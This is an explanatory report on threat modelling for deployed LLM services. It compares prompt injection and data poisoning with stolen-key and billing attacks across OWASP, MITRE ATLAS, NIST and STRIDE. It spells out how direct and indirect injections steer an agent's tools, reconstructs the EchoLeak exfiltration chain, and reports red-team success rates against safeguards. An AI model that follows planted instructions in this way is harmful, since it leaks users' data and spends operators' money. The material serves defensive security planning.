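# Threat modelling for deployed LLM services: attacks on inputs and data versus attacks on identity and billing

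## How a deployed LLM service works and what an attacker can want from it

A deployed LLM service is a product that sends requests to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, and then displays the model's answers or acts on them. Common examples are customer-support assistants, coding helpers and email summarisers. Attacks on these services fall into two broad categories. Input-and-data attacks use what the model reads or learns from, such as a message, a document or a training set. Identity-and-billing attacks exploit the accounts, credentials and metered charges around the model, regardless of what anyone asks it. Security budgets are limited, and people who defend these services disagree about which category to address first.

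The owner of an LLM service needs a threat model, which is a structured account of what the service must protect, who might attack it, how they might do so, and what the owner will do about each attack. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) reduces the work to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about each problem, and whether the team did a good job.

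The wording of the questions is deliberate. Teams often change the first one to "what are we building?", and Shostack warns that this leads them to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change, instead of the part they are changing now. Asking what to *do* about a threat, rather than how to fix it, leaves more options open. A company can mitigate a risk, eliminate it (by dropping the feature, for example), accept it, or transfer it to somebody else.

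### One request, from login to invoice

An online shop might run a support assistant that answers questions about orders and can issue small refunds. The *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, classes this as a Scope 3 service because the company writes its own application but rents another company's model. AWS gives nearly the same example, a support chatbot that calls Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models.

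A customer signs in with a password, and the login system returns a session token, a temporary secret that the browser sends with every later message. The shop treats whoever holds this token as the customer. The customer asks for a refund because a parcel is a week late. The application, meaning the website and the server behind it, reads the customer's identity from the session and passes it on with the message. The application also holds the password to the order database.

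The orchestration code comes next and decides what the model will see. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models a hospital assistant with a similar layout, in which an orchestrator plans the steps, calls tools and carries intermediate results between them. The shop's orchestrator combines the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that seem relevant into one long text, the prompt. Because the prompt mixes trusted and untrusted text, it is open to prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the chat and indirect if the attacker plants it in something the model will read later, such as an email or a web page.

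The documents come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the orchestrator searches the shop's help articles and old support tickets and adds the best matches to the prompt before the model answers. The orchestrator has read permission on the document store, and its security depends on everyone who can write to that store. AWS points out that models don't apply access control to data inside the model or in the prompt. Before sending the prompt, the code therefore has to remove any data this customer isn't allowed to see.

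A company can also supply its knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the company's own examples. The shop then has to trust its training examples instead of its documents, and mistakes are harder to undo. According to AWS, the only fully effective way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training set and train a new version. Fine-tuning is also getting harder to buy, since OpenAI has closed its service to new users.

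To pay the refund, the assistant needs a tool. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for developers, uses the example of a chatbot that produces insurance quotes. In an older copy of the guide, the model writes a request that names the quote tool and includes the details it has collected from the customer. The tool then returns a result, which the model turns into a reply. A model that can call tools in this way over several steps is an agent. In the shop, the orchestration code calls the payment system with the shop's own credential, trusting a request that the model wrote after reading text from strangers.

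The prompt leaves the company through a gateway, a program that attaches a credential, forwards the request to the model provider, keeps a log and can refuse requests above a limit. Small services often skip the gateway and call the provider directly. One of the two forms of credential is an API key, a secret string that lets software use a service and identifies the account to bill. In Anthropic's guide, developers keep the key in an environment variable, a setting outside the program's code. Anyone who copies the key can usually use it from anywhere.

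A cloud identity is a named account for a person or a program at a cloud host, and an administrator attaches permissions to it one by one. On Bedrock, the permission to run a model is bedrock:InvokeModel. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a set of personal study notes, sensibly recommends that a policy granting this permission for every model be narrowed to the models in use. Cloud identities also make calls easier to trace. According to AWS's *Layer 3*, a guide to governing AI platforms, Amazon's logging tools capture every call to Bedrock and record actions by user, role or service, whereas a key shared by a whole team doesn't identify who used it.

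The provider checks the credential, runs the model and counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and generate. OpenAI gives the charge for a request as a sum of three terms:

cost = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input rate) + (cached input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × cached rate) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output rate)

Cached input is text, such as the standing instructions, that the provider has processed recently and reuses at a discount. The rates vary enormously by model. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The stronger model in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* costs $8 and $40. An older worked example from Anthropic assumes about 3,700 tokens per support conversation. If 3,000 of those are uncached input and 700 are output, 10,000 conversations cost $6.50 on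 Haiku and $520 on Fable. (Newer Claude models cut the same text into roughly 30% more tokens, which raises both figures.)

Unless the shop has restricted its credential to the cheap model, a thief who takes it can exploit that eightyfold gap by ordering the expensive one. Fable's fast mode doubles the price again. OpenAI also bills for the pages that its web search tool retrieves and feeds to the model, so anyone who can make the assistant fetch more material can raise the bill without a credential.

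The last step is billing. When a company buys Claude through Anthropic's own platform on AWS, Anthropic reports usage to Amazon's marketplace every hour, and the company receives an invoice after each month. A console shows spending in real time, but this helps only if someone checks it. The provider assumes that the customer agreed to any usage made with a valid credential. If the customer did not, the two may dispute who pays.

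### What can go wrong

A common aid for this question is STRIDE, six categories of threat that Microsoft uses in its own software development. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, a review that draws on 198 works about attacks and defences, adapt the categories to language models. In the shop they look like this:

| Category | Meaning | Example in the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
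| Spoofing | Using somebody else's identity | A thief sends requests with the shop's API key |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An intruder rewrites the refund policy in the document store |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A user denies requesting a refund, and the shop kept no log |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people with no right to it | The assistant reveals another customer's address |
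| Denial of service | Making the service unavailable to valid users | A flood of long requests exhausts the shop's quota |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers beyond one's own | A customer's message triggers a refund that only staff may approve |

The rows overlap a good deal in practice. Moia and colleagues apply STRIDE to an LLM application in the cloud and classify the theft of an API key or session token as spoofing, tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. An attacker with that one secret can read data, try to manipulate the model and use up the victim's LLM tokens.

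### What attackers want

STRIDE sorts threats by what happens to the system. If we sort them by the attacker's goal instead, the choice between the two families seems less clear, because either family can serve each goal.

| Goal | Through what the model reads or learns | Through accounts and charges |
|---|---|---|
| Data | An injected instruction makes the assistant disclose order records | A thief logs in as a staff member and reads the conversation logs |
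| Actions | Hidden text in an email triggers the refund tool | A thief calls the refund system with the shop's credential |
| Influence over answers | A planted help article misstates the returns policy | An intruder with an administrator's account edits the standing instructions |
| Free computing | A visitor talks the assistant into unrelated work, such as writing code | A thief runs models on the shop's API key |
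| Damage to the victim | Planted text makes the answers useless | An attacker runs up charges or exhausts the quota |
| A copy of the model | Someone collects thousands of answers and trains an imitation on them | An intruder downloads the files of a model that the company hosts itself |

The last row depends on the set-up. Our shop rents its model, so the provider holds the model's files. A thief with the shop's key could only build an imitation of the model, and the shop would pay for the usage. As for damage, Moia and colleagues give extortion, harm to a brand and political protest as the usual motives for attacks on availability.

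An attack on inputs can also lead to an attack on identity and billing. Moia and colleagues list three ways to steal a user's API key: indirect prompt injection, ordinary credential theft (such as phishing) and malware. An attacker who starts with a poisoned web page may end up with a working key, and then no longer needs the model to make mistakes.

This is why the two families are defined by the attacker's route rather than by the harm. A planted document that sends an agent into an expensive loop is an input-and-data attack, even though the harm is a larger bill. A stolen key is an identity-and-billing attack, even if the thief uses it to read private conversations. Nagaraja and Bahsi instead use three groups: conventional attacks on the platform, attacks on the machine-learning model, and conversational attacks such as prompt injection. OWASP (a non-profit that publishes software-security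 guidance), MITRE ATLAS and NIST have their own catalogues. The two families also leave out some threats, such as an unpatched web server or a dishonest employee, which can do as much damage to an LLM service as to any other.

The severity scores that Moia and colleagues gave to attacks on their cloud application provide little basis for ranking one family above the other. They used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Impersonating a user, for example with a stolen key, scored 6.4. Steering the model with a hostile web page scored 5.9, and a malicious request that leads the application to run harmful code written by the model scored 7.1. These gaps are small, and Moia and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect their own interpretations.

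They also counted only technical impact, not business impact, so a $500 bill and a $500,000 bill would score the same. The rating depends on the scoring method too. In their general list of threats, "token wasting" (using up a paid service in the victim's name) rates as medium under CVSS but critical under OWASP's risk-rating method, which also includes the attacker's motive.

### Who defends what

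The model provider, the cloud host, the company that deploys the service and the end user share the defence. Microsoft divides an AI product into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application on top of it, and the way people use it. It says that whoever performs a task is generally responsible for it.

The model provider secures the model and the systems that run it, and usually supplies some built-in filtering of harmful inputs and outputs. The cloud host secures its buildings, networks and rental service. For example, according to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon handles incidents in Bedrock itself, while customers handle those on their own side. A firm that both makes and hosts the model has both roles.

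The deploying company is responsible for most of the rest. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* states that a customer is always responsible for its data, its identities and access, the devices that connect to the service, and its configuration choices. Microsoft also makes the customer responsible for addressing prompt injection through input validation, access controls and monitoring. End users are responsible for their own passwords and devices, and to some extent for what they paste into the chat. Moia and colleagues describe an attack in which a person copies text from a malicious website and pastes it into the chat without noticing that it contains hidden instructions.

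Microsoft and Amazon sell these services, so their division of responsibility is best read as the sellers' position, but the shop still has to plan around it. Under this division, the shop is responsible for dealing with both a prompt injection through a help article and a stolen API key, and has to cover both from the same budget.

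## How the standard taxonomies divide the attack surface

Security teams usually build a threat model by checking their system against a published list of threats, so the list influences what they look for. Four such lists, or taxonomies, are in common use for LLM services, and each divides attacks by a different rule.

Suppose an outsider plants a false returns policy among the online shop's help articles, and the support assistant starts quoting it to customers. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications sorts threats by the kind of failure in the application, and classes this as data poisoning. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour, sorts by tactic (what the attacker wants from a step) and technique (how the attacker gets it). The planted article is a poisoning technique that serves the tactic of persistence, or keeping a foothold. NIST AI 100-2, from the US standards agency, sorts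 by the attacker's goal and the stage of the model's life, so the planted article is an attack on integrity after deployment. STRIDE sorts by what happens to the system, and classes the planted article as tampering.

All four descriptions are correct, and a defender who follows any of them will look at the document store. The schemes differ much more in how they describe attacks on accounts and billing.

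### What OWASP changed in 2026

OWASP published its current list in August 2026 and counted more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours (OWASP, 2026). Unlike the other three schemes, OWASP ranks its entries. The order comes mostly from a vote among practitioners, which OWASP adjusted for the first time using records of real incidents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security-testing vendor Invicti, and *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, from the training company HackerDNA, describe the entries as follows.

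| 2026 entry | 2025 rank | What it covers | Change of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1 | Input that makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | Adds instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and instructions that persist in memory |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Private data that escapes through answers, tool calls or logs | Little change |
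| 3. Excessive Agency | 6 | A model with more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs | Adds links to OWASP's separate list for agents |
| 4. Supply Chain | 3 | Compromised models, datasets and software from other parties | Includes misplaced trust in model files |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Corrupted training data, retrieved documents or models | Absorbs sabotage through fine-tuning |
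| 6. Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Requests that cost the victim far more than the attacker | Shifts from denial of service to cost |
| 7. Misinformation | 9 | Wrong but convincing output | Adds wrong output that other software acts on |
| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | Disclosure of material in the prompt that users should not see | Formerly System Prompt Leakage, which covered only the standing instructions |
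| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the similarity search behind RAG and agent memory | None |
| 10. Improper Output Handling | 5 | Model output that reaches another program unchecked | Adds command-line terminals and programs that fetch linked images automatically |

These entries are different kinds of things. Prompt Injection is an attack, Excessive Agency is a design mistake that a company can make even if nobody attacks it, and Misinformation is an outcome. One incident can therefore fall under several entries. If hidden text in an email makes the shop's assistant pay a refund, the text is Prompt Injection and the refund tool's overly broad permissions are Excessive Agency.

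The renamed eighth entry has widened the most. Hidden context can include user roles, permission models, retrieved policies and tool descriptions, according to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026). Meiri's team at Akamai studied more than 170 AI assistants and found that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive data but still reveal which tools it has and what its limits are. An attacker can use those details to write a more precise injection. Akamai is about to sell a detector for this kind of probing, so it has an interest in the category. SC Media reports that OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover the hidden context and keeping credentials out of it.

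OWASP limits the LLM Top 10 to models that work as components inside an application. For models that can call tools, remember earlier sessions and cause effects in other systems, OWASP refers readers to its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. The shop's assistant answers questions and also issues refunds, so the shop needs both lists.

### Where a stolen key belongs

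None of the ten titles mentions accounts or credentials. A stolen API key would most obviously fall under Unbounded Consumption, but in the 2025 edition that entry was mainly about missing limits. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes an application that "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being one run of the model. Its examples include floods of requests, oversized inputs and denial of wallet (driving up a victim's metered charges), but none involves a stolen key. The only theft it covers is of the model, whose behaviour an attacker copies through repeated queries. The access controls it recommends protect model repositories and training environments.

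The 2026 wording is broader. In a passage that Invicti quotes, OWASP says attackers can trigger expensive computation "whether through crafted prompts, stolen credentials, or manipulated workflows". The charges a thief runs up therefore belong under Unbounded Consumption. If the key leaked from the assistant's hidden instructions, the leak counts as Sensitive Information Disclosure. But no entry deals mainly with thefts that don't involve the model, such as copying a key from a developer's laptop.

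This affects which controls a team will choose. Most of the 2025 entry's remedies, such as checking the size of inputs and limiting how many requests each user can send, would normally be built into the application. A thief with the shop's provider key can bypass the application, so even if the shop held every customer to 20 messages an hour, the thief could still send thousands of requests directly to the provider. The 2026 entry adds spending caps, which also apply to the thief's requests if the provider enforces them on the whole account. Even then, a cap only limits the loss, and someone still has to notice the theft and cancel the key.

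ATLAS deals with the stolen key more directly because it is organized around what the attacker does. Vectra AI's *How MITRE ATLAS Helps Detect LLM Attacks in Cloud AI* lists the technique Valid Accounts under the tactic of initial access. ATLAS also has a case study of LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run models at someone else's expense. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the case study, the attackers put a reverse proxy, a server that relays other people's requests, in front of the stolen access and could use it to sell that access to criminals. Victims could lose thousands of dollars a day.

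MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* is a separate technique for attacks meant to run up the victim's bill. It describes two basic forms, many cheap requests or a few very expensive ones, and adds a third for agents. MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption* covers this third form, in which the attacker uses prompt injection or poisoned tool data to push an agent into wasteful tool calls.

MITRE separates cost harvesting from resource hijacking, in which attackers use the victim's resources for their own purposes. By that rule, LLMjacking is not cost harvesting, since the thief wants the model's answers and the bill is a side effect. The two techniques can produce identical invoices, so the distinction makes little difference to a company setting a spending cap, but it helps an investigator predict what the attacker will do next. ATLAS has a case study for LLMjacking, whereas insidejob's *Cost Harvesting*,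 a copy of ATLAS data from April 2026, rates cost harvesting as feasible but not publicly demonstrated.

### What each scheme leaves out

The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, covers attacks on machine learning itself. NIST separates attacks during training from attacks after deployment, then groups attackers by whether they want to break a system's availability, violate its integrity or compromise privacy. For generative models, NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions the maker placed on the model.

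Dividing attacks by stage is useful because a planted help article is much easier to remove than planted training examples. But the scheme has no natural place for a stolen key, since the thief uses the model as its maker intended, on somebody else's account. The misuse category doesn't always fit, because a thief who wants free help with programming may never ask for anything the maker forbids.

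In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should treat attacks on LLM applications as a normal operating condition and monitor for them constantly. They define their scope more explicitly, limiting it to threats that arise during deployment and are intrinsic to such applications, which excludes attacks on training and weaknesses of ordinary software. Their fourteen categories include prompt injection, live data poisoning and "DoS or Unbounded Loops", but none for stolen credentials, even though they describe authentication and access control as functions of the application.

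The narrow scope is reasonable in a paper about a new problem, but it also limits the monitoring that Zhang and colleagues propose, which they derive from their fourteen categories. For instructions planted in retrieved documents, they recommend recording which documents the search returned, where those came from, how fresh they are and whether anyone has altered them. A thief's requests go directly to the provider and leave none of those traces. A company that based its logs on the fourteen categories alone could monitor its document store closely and still not detect the theft until the invoice arrived.

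Ordinary software faults can do the same harm as attacks specific to LLMs. Moia and colleagues mention a problem with ChatGPT's open-source dependencies that leaked active users' names, email addresses and payment addresses. Zhang and colleagues' scope excludes this leak, but would include the theft of the same data by prompt injection. Moia and colleagues take the wider view that an LLM system inherits the threats of common software, and that a security assessment should cover all of the system's components.

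ATLAS and STRIDE have little room for failures without an attacker. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* argues that OWASP's incident data point to these failures as the most expensive: the model was wrong, and something downstream relied on its output. Only OWASP's list gives them a clear place, under its entry for Misinformation.

STRIDE is also limited because it records the violation but not the route the attack took. Direct and indirect injection can fall into the same categories, even though a company would defend against the first at the chat window and the second wherever it takes in emails and documents. Moia and colleagues partly address this by tracking design choices separately, including where prompts come from and whether the system shares its infrastructure.

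### Six attacks under four schemes

Classifying the same attacks under every scheme makes the differences easier to see. The STRIDE classification of the stolen key comes from Moia and colleagues. The other STRIDE cells and the nearest fits under NIST are judgements, and another analyst might place some differently.

| Attack | OWASP 2026 | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
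| Direct injection | Prompt Injection | LLM Prompt Injection, direct | After deployment; misuse, integrity or privacy | Elevation of privilege or information disclosure, depending on the result |
| Indirect injection | Prompt Injection | LLM Prompt Injection, indirect | After deployment; integrity, privacy or availability | The same as for direct injection |
| Poisoned document store | Data and Model Poisoning; also Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | RAG Poisoning | After deployment; integrity | Tampering |
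| Stolen key | Unbounded Consumption for the charges; no clear entry for the theft | Valid Accounts | No clear place | Spoofing, tampering, information disclosure and denial of service |
| Deliberately inflated bill | Unbounded Consumption | Cost Harvesting | After deployment; availability is the nearest fit | Denial of service is the nearest fit |
| Mass copying of a model's answers | Unbounded Consumption, going by the 2025 text | Extract AI Model | After deployment; privacy | Information disclosure |

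The three schemes designed for AI (OWASP, ATLAS and NIST) each have a clear place for injection, and OWASP lists it first. Only ATLAS has a clear place for a stolen key. OWASP covers one of the consequences of a stolen key, and NIST hardly covers the theft at all. In STRIDE, a stolen key falls into four of the six categories, so a company that assigns each category to a different team could split responsibility for it among four teams.

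Attacks on billing also fit badly under STRIDE. An attacker who triples the shop's charges may leave the assistant working for every customer, so the attack counts as denial of service only if the money or the quota runs out. OWASP fixed this weakness in its own list by shifting from denial of service to cost.

The taxonomies differ more on where to place mass copying than on any other attack in the table. According to RAND's *Model Extraction*, an attacker who faces no rate limits can copy a model at a fraction of the original's cost. OWASP dropped its separate entry for model theft in the 2025 edition, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes, and now groups the attack with excessive use. NIST treats model extraction as a privacy matter, and ATLAS treats it as a way of taking something out of the system. An operations team, a privacy officer and a security team could each read one of these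 schemes and reasonably conclude that they were responsible for the problem, or that someone else was.

### From a category to an owner

Categories affect how companies handle security problems. HackerDNA points out that OWASP's identifiers appear in reports by penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and describe what they find. A finding with a recognised label can go straight into a compliance register, where somebody has to close it. Vendors use the labels too. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, which backs the list, told OWASP that the agreement between experts and incident data on Excessive Agency "tells enterprises where to start".

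A threat without a category gets none of this help. Suppose the shop assigns every entry on OWASP's list to a team. Prompt Injection goes to the team that writes the assistant's instructions, and Data and Model Poisoning to the team that maintains the help articles. Unbounded Consumption goes to the team that runs the servers, which sets a limit on messages per customer and closes the ticket. All the assigned work is done, but nobody has checked who holds the provider key or who would cancel it.

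The ranking can mislead in a similar way. A company that funds defences in the order of OWASP's list won't get to charges run up with a stolen key until number six, although OWASP gave that rank to a whole category and never ranked key theft separately. It is hard to say how often companies make these mistakes, because the argument is based on how organisations usually divide work, not on a count of neglected keys.

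A good reply is that ordinary security standards already cover credentials. OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications ranks broken access control first. ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of attacks on computer systems, covers stolen accounts. An appendix to the 2026 LLM guide maps the guide's ten risks to nine frameworks, including ATT&CK and ATLAS but not NIST AI 100-2 or STRIDE. Mend.io says that security teams have had limited permissions, short-lived credentials and spending limits for twenty years, and that these carry over to AI. On this view, a specialist list should cover what is new, because repeating all of computer security in every AI guide would make the new material hard to find.

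The reply is mostly right about the controls but less convincing on whether anyone has applied them to this key. Mend.io, which sells tools for finding AI components, also says that very few enterprises have a defensible inventory of the AI components that can act on their systems, and it warns that teams set up components without telling the security department. A general credentials policy doesn't protect a key that the security department doesn't know about. Metered models also make the long-standing practice of limiting the number of requests less effective. Invicti reports that OWASP no longer considers such a limit sufficient, because one request can cost much more than another.

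OWASP doesn't limit its list strictly to risks that are new with LLMs. HackerDNA notes that the entry on vector search cites ordinary authentication flaws in two products, Milvus and RAGFlow. If a missing login check belongs on the list when it exposes a document store, it is hard to see why a stolen key should be listed only for the charges it causes. The shop can add the provider key to its own threat model, and name someone responsible for it, without waiting for OWASP.

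## The case for putting prompt manipulation first

People who would prioritise defences against prompt injection argue that it exploits the way language models work, and that nobody knows how to remove the weakness. Practitioners voted it the top risk on OWASP's list for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. It would miss the top ten on incident counts alone, but OWASP attributes the low count to how hard teams already defend against it.

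David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sets out the technical argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. Most websites query their databases in SQL. If a website builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can enter a command and the database will run it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

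Language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. The prompt reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. A developer can label part of the prompt as data, and a model's maker can train it to ignore instructions in that part. Both measures make an attack less likely to work, but neither rules one out. David C therefore sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as developers fixed SQL injection, though this judgement is about current models and may not hold for all possible ones.

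David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but with a language model they can only make the trick harder and limit the damage. If David C is right, companies will always have to defend against injection, and they shouldn't use a language model for any job where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

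### How an injection works

A direct injection against the online shop might be a chat message disguised as a notice from the shop, perhaps one lifting the refund limit. The model's training usually leads it to follow the shop's standing instructions instead. If it follows the attacker's message, its reply contains a request to the refund tool. The orchestrator can't distinguish this request from a legitimate one, so the shop pays the refund unless another check stops it.

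An indirect injection might sit in a support email, a product review or a comment in a code file. If it is in an email, it has no effect until an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The orchestrator then fetches the email along with the others, and the model may follow the injected instructions using the employee's permissions. The attacker needs no account and doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them.

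The employee may never find out about the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most attacks had to do harm without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make an agent mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Many agents keep a log of their actions, but the logs are too long for most users to check.

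The damage an injection can do depends on what a company connects to the model. A model that only writes text can mislead a reader, but one with tools can spend money or delete files. David C advises assuming that the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Memory makes the attack last longer, because an instruction saved to an agent's memory affects every later session that reads it, as Invicti notes in its summary of OWASP's 2026 guide.

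Attackers can also reach a model through images, because an agent that operates a computer through screenshots also reads the advertisements and sidebars on the page. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts in the competition's computer-use scenarios, compared with 8.9% when it used text-based tools.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email and company files. Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which began with one email from outside the company.

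The email was worded like an ordinary business request to a person, so Microsoft's injection detector didn't flag it. Later, when the employee asked Copilot a question about internal work, Copilot's search pulled the email into the prompt alongside confidential material. The planted instructions led Copilot to write some of that material into a web address in its answer. Copilot's filter for removing outside links missed the format the attackers chose. The address was marked as an image, so the chat window tried to load it without waiting for a click. A list of approved sites should have blocked the request, but a Microsoft service on the list passed it on to the attackers' server.

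Any email or file that the employee could open was at risk. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw a CVSS severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after it was reported, and customers didn't have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's recent changes include stripping that link format and embedded images from incoming outside material. These changes close EchoLeak's routes in and out, but they don't make the model immune to planted instructions.

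Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that took data from a production system. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) counts about a dozen products in which researchers had already shown similar attacks. Nobody has found evidence that criminals used EchoLeak. It is good evidence that an attacker can get past several defences in a row, but not of how often attackers try.

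### How often injections succeed now

Many of the public figures come from Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI. Anthropic and OpenAI report tests based on Gray Swan's competitions, as does the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the start-up Reflection. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

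The rules favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

Newer models resist these attacks much better. Gray Swan turned successful attacks from its competitions in early 2026 into a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks. Anthropic reports that an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt at a scenario, and a 1.0% chance within 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the other developers' models that Anthropic lists fall between 24% and 53%. The comparison is rough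 because the companies ran slightly different sets of attacks with different safeguards.

A fixed benchmark also understates what a determined attacker can do, because its attacks were written for other models. Anthropic therefore ran tests in which Gray Swan's automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. A separate browser test reused attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026 and since followed by Fable 5.2.

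| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no injection safeguards | Scenarios breached | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
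| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In the coding and computer tests, the safeguards are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test adds a filter that blocks dangerous actions. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three-quarters but prevented a breach in only two scenarios, so an attacker who can keep trying still succeeds in almost every scenario. The browser safeguards stopped every attack, though each scenario faced only ten attempts, using attacks developed against an older model. Dziemian and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers have broken defences whose own tests had reported no successful attacks.

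Anthropic has a separate filter that sends risky cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and this explains the coding results. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed no injections. It might not have resisted the rest, because the filter may have removed the most dangerous attacks. But a company that buys a model for its resistance to injection should check which model will answer when a filter redirects a request.

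### Why a low rate is not enough

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of another. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. With a success rate of p per attempt, an attacker needs about 0.69 ÷ p attempts for an even chance, which is 69 at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections. At that rate, an attacker would need about 330 independent attempts for an even chance.

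Making a model ten times as resistant thus forces the attacker to make ten times as many attempts. That helps a great deal if each attempt is expensive or likely to raise an alarm, but much less if an attempt is an email to a public support address. Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent may read thousands of outside messages and documents a day, so even a low success rate can matter.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger when some targets are much easier than others. In the older coding test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 200 attempts on each of the 40 scenarios would almost certainly have breached them all, but nine were never breached. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8%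 of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, although the formula predicts near certainty by then.

For a buyer, the share of scenarios breached after many attempts is more useful than the average success rate per attempt. For example, if one assistant in a hundred always followed injected instructions and the other 99 never did, the average rate would be 1%, but a hundred attempts on one randomly chosen assistant would still have only a 1% chance of even one success.

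The formula understates the danger when attackers learn. One template in the competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, with only small changes of wording. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker can therefore practise on their own copy of a model and send the shop only the attacks that worked. Across the whole competition, however, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so a constant rate was a fair approximation for a large group of attackers.

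Detection helps the defender. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine their text, and recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attack early. If the shop blocks a sender after five suspicious emails, that sender gets five attempts, and a 1% success rate per attempt gives about a 5% chance that at least one succeeds. The attacker can switch to another address, but each switch takes some effort.

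### Limiting what the model can do

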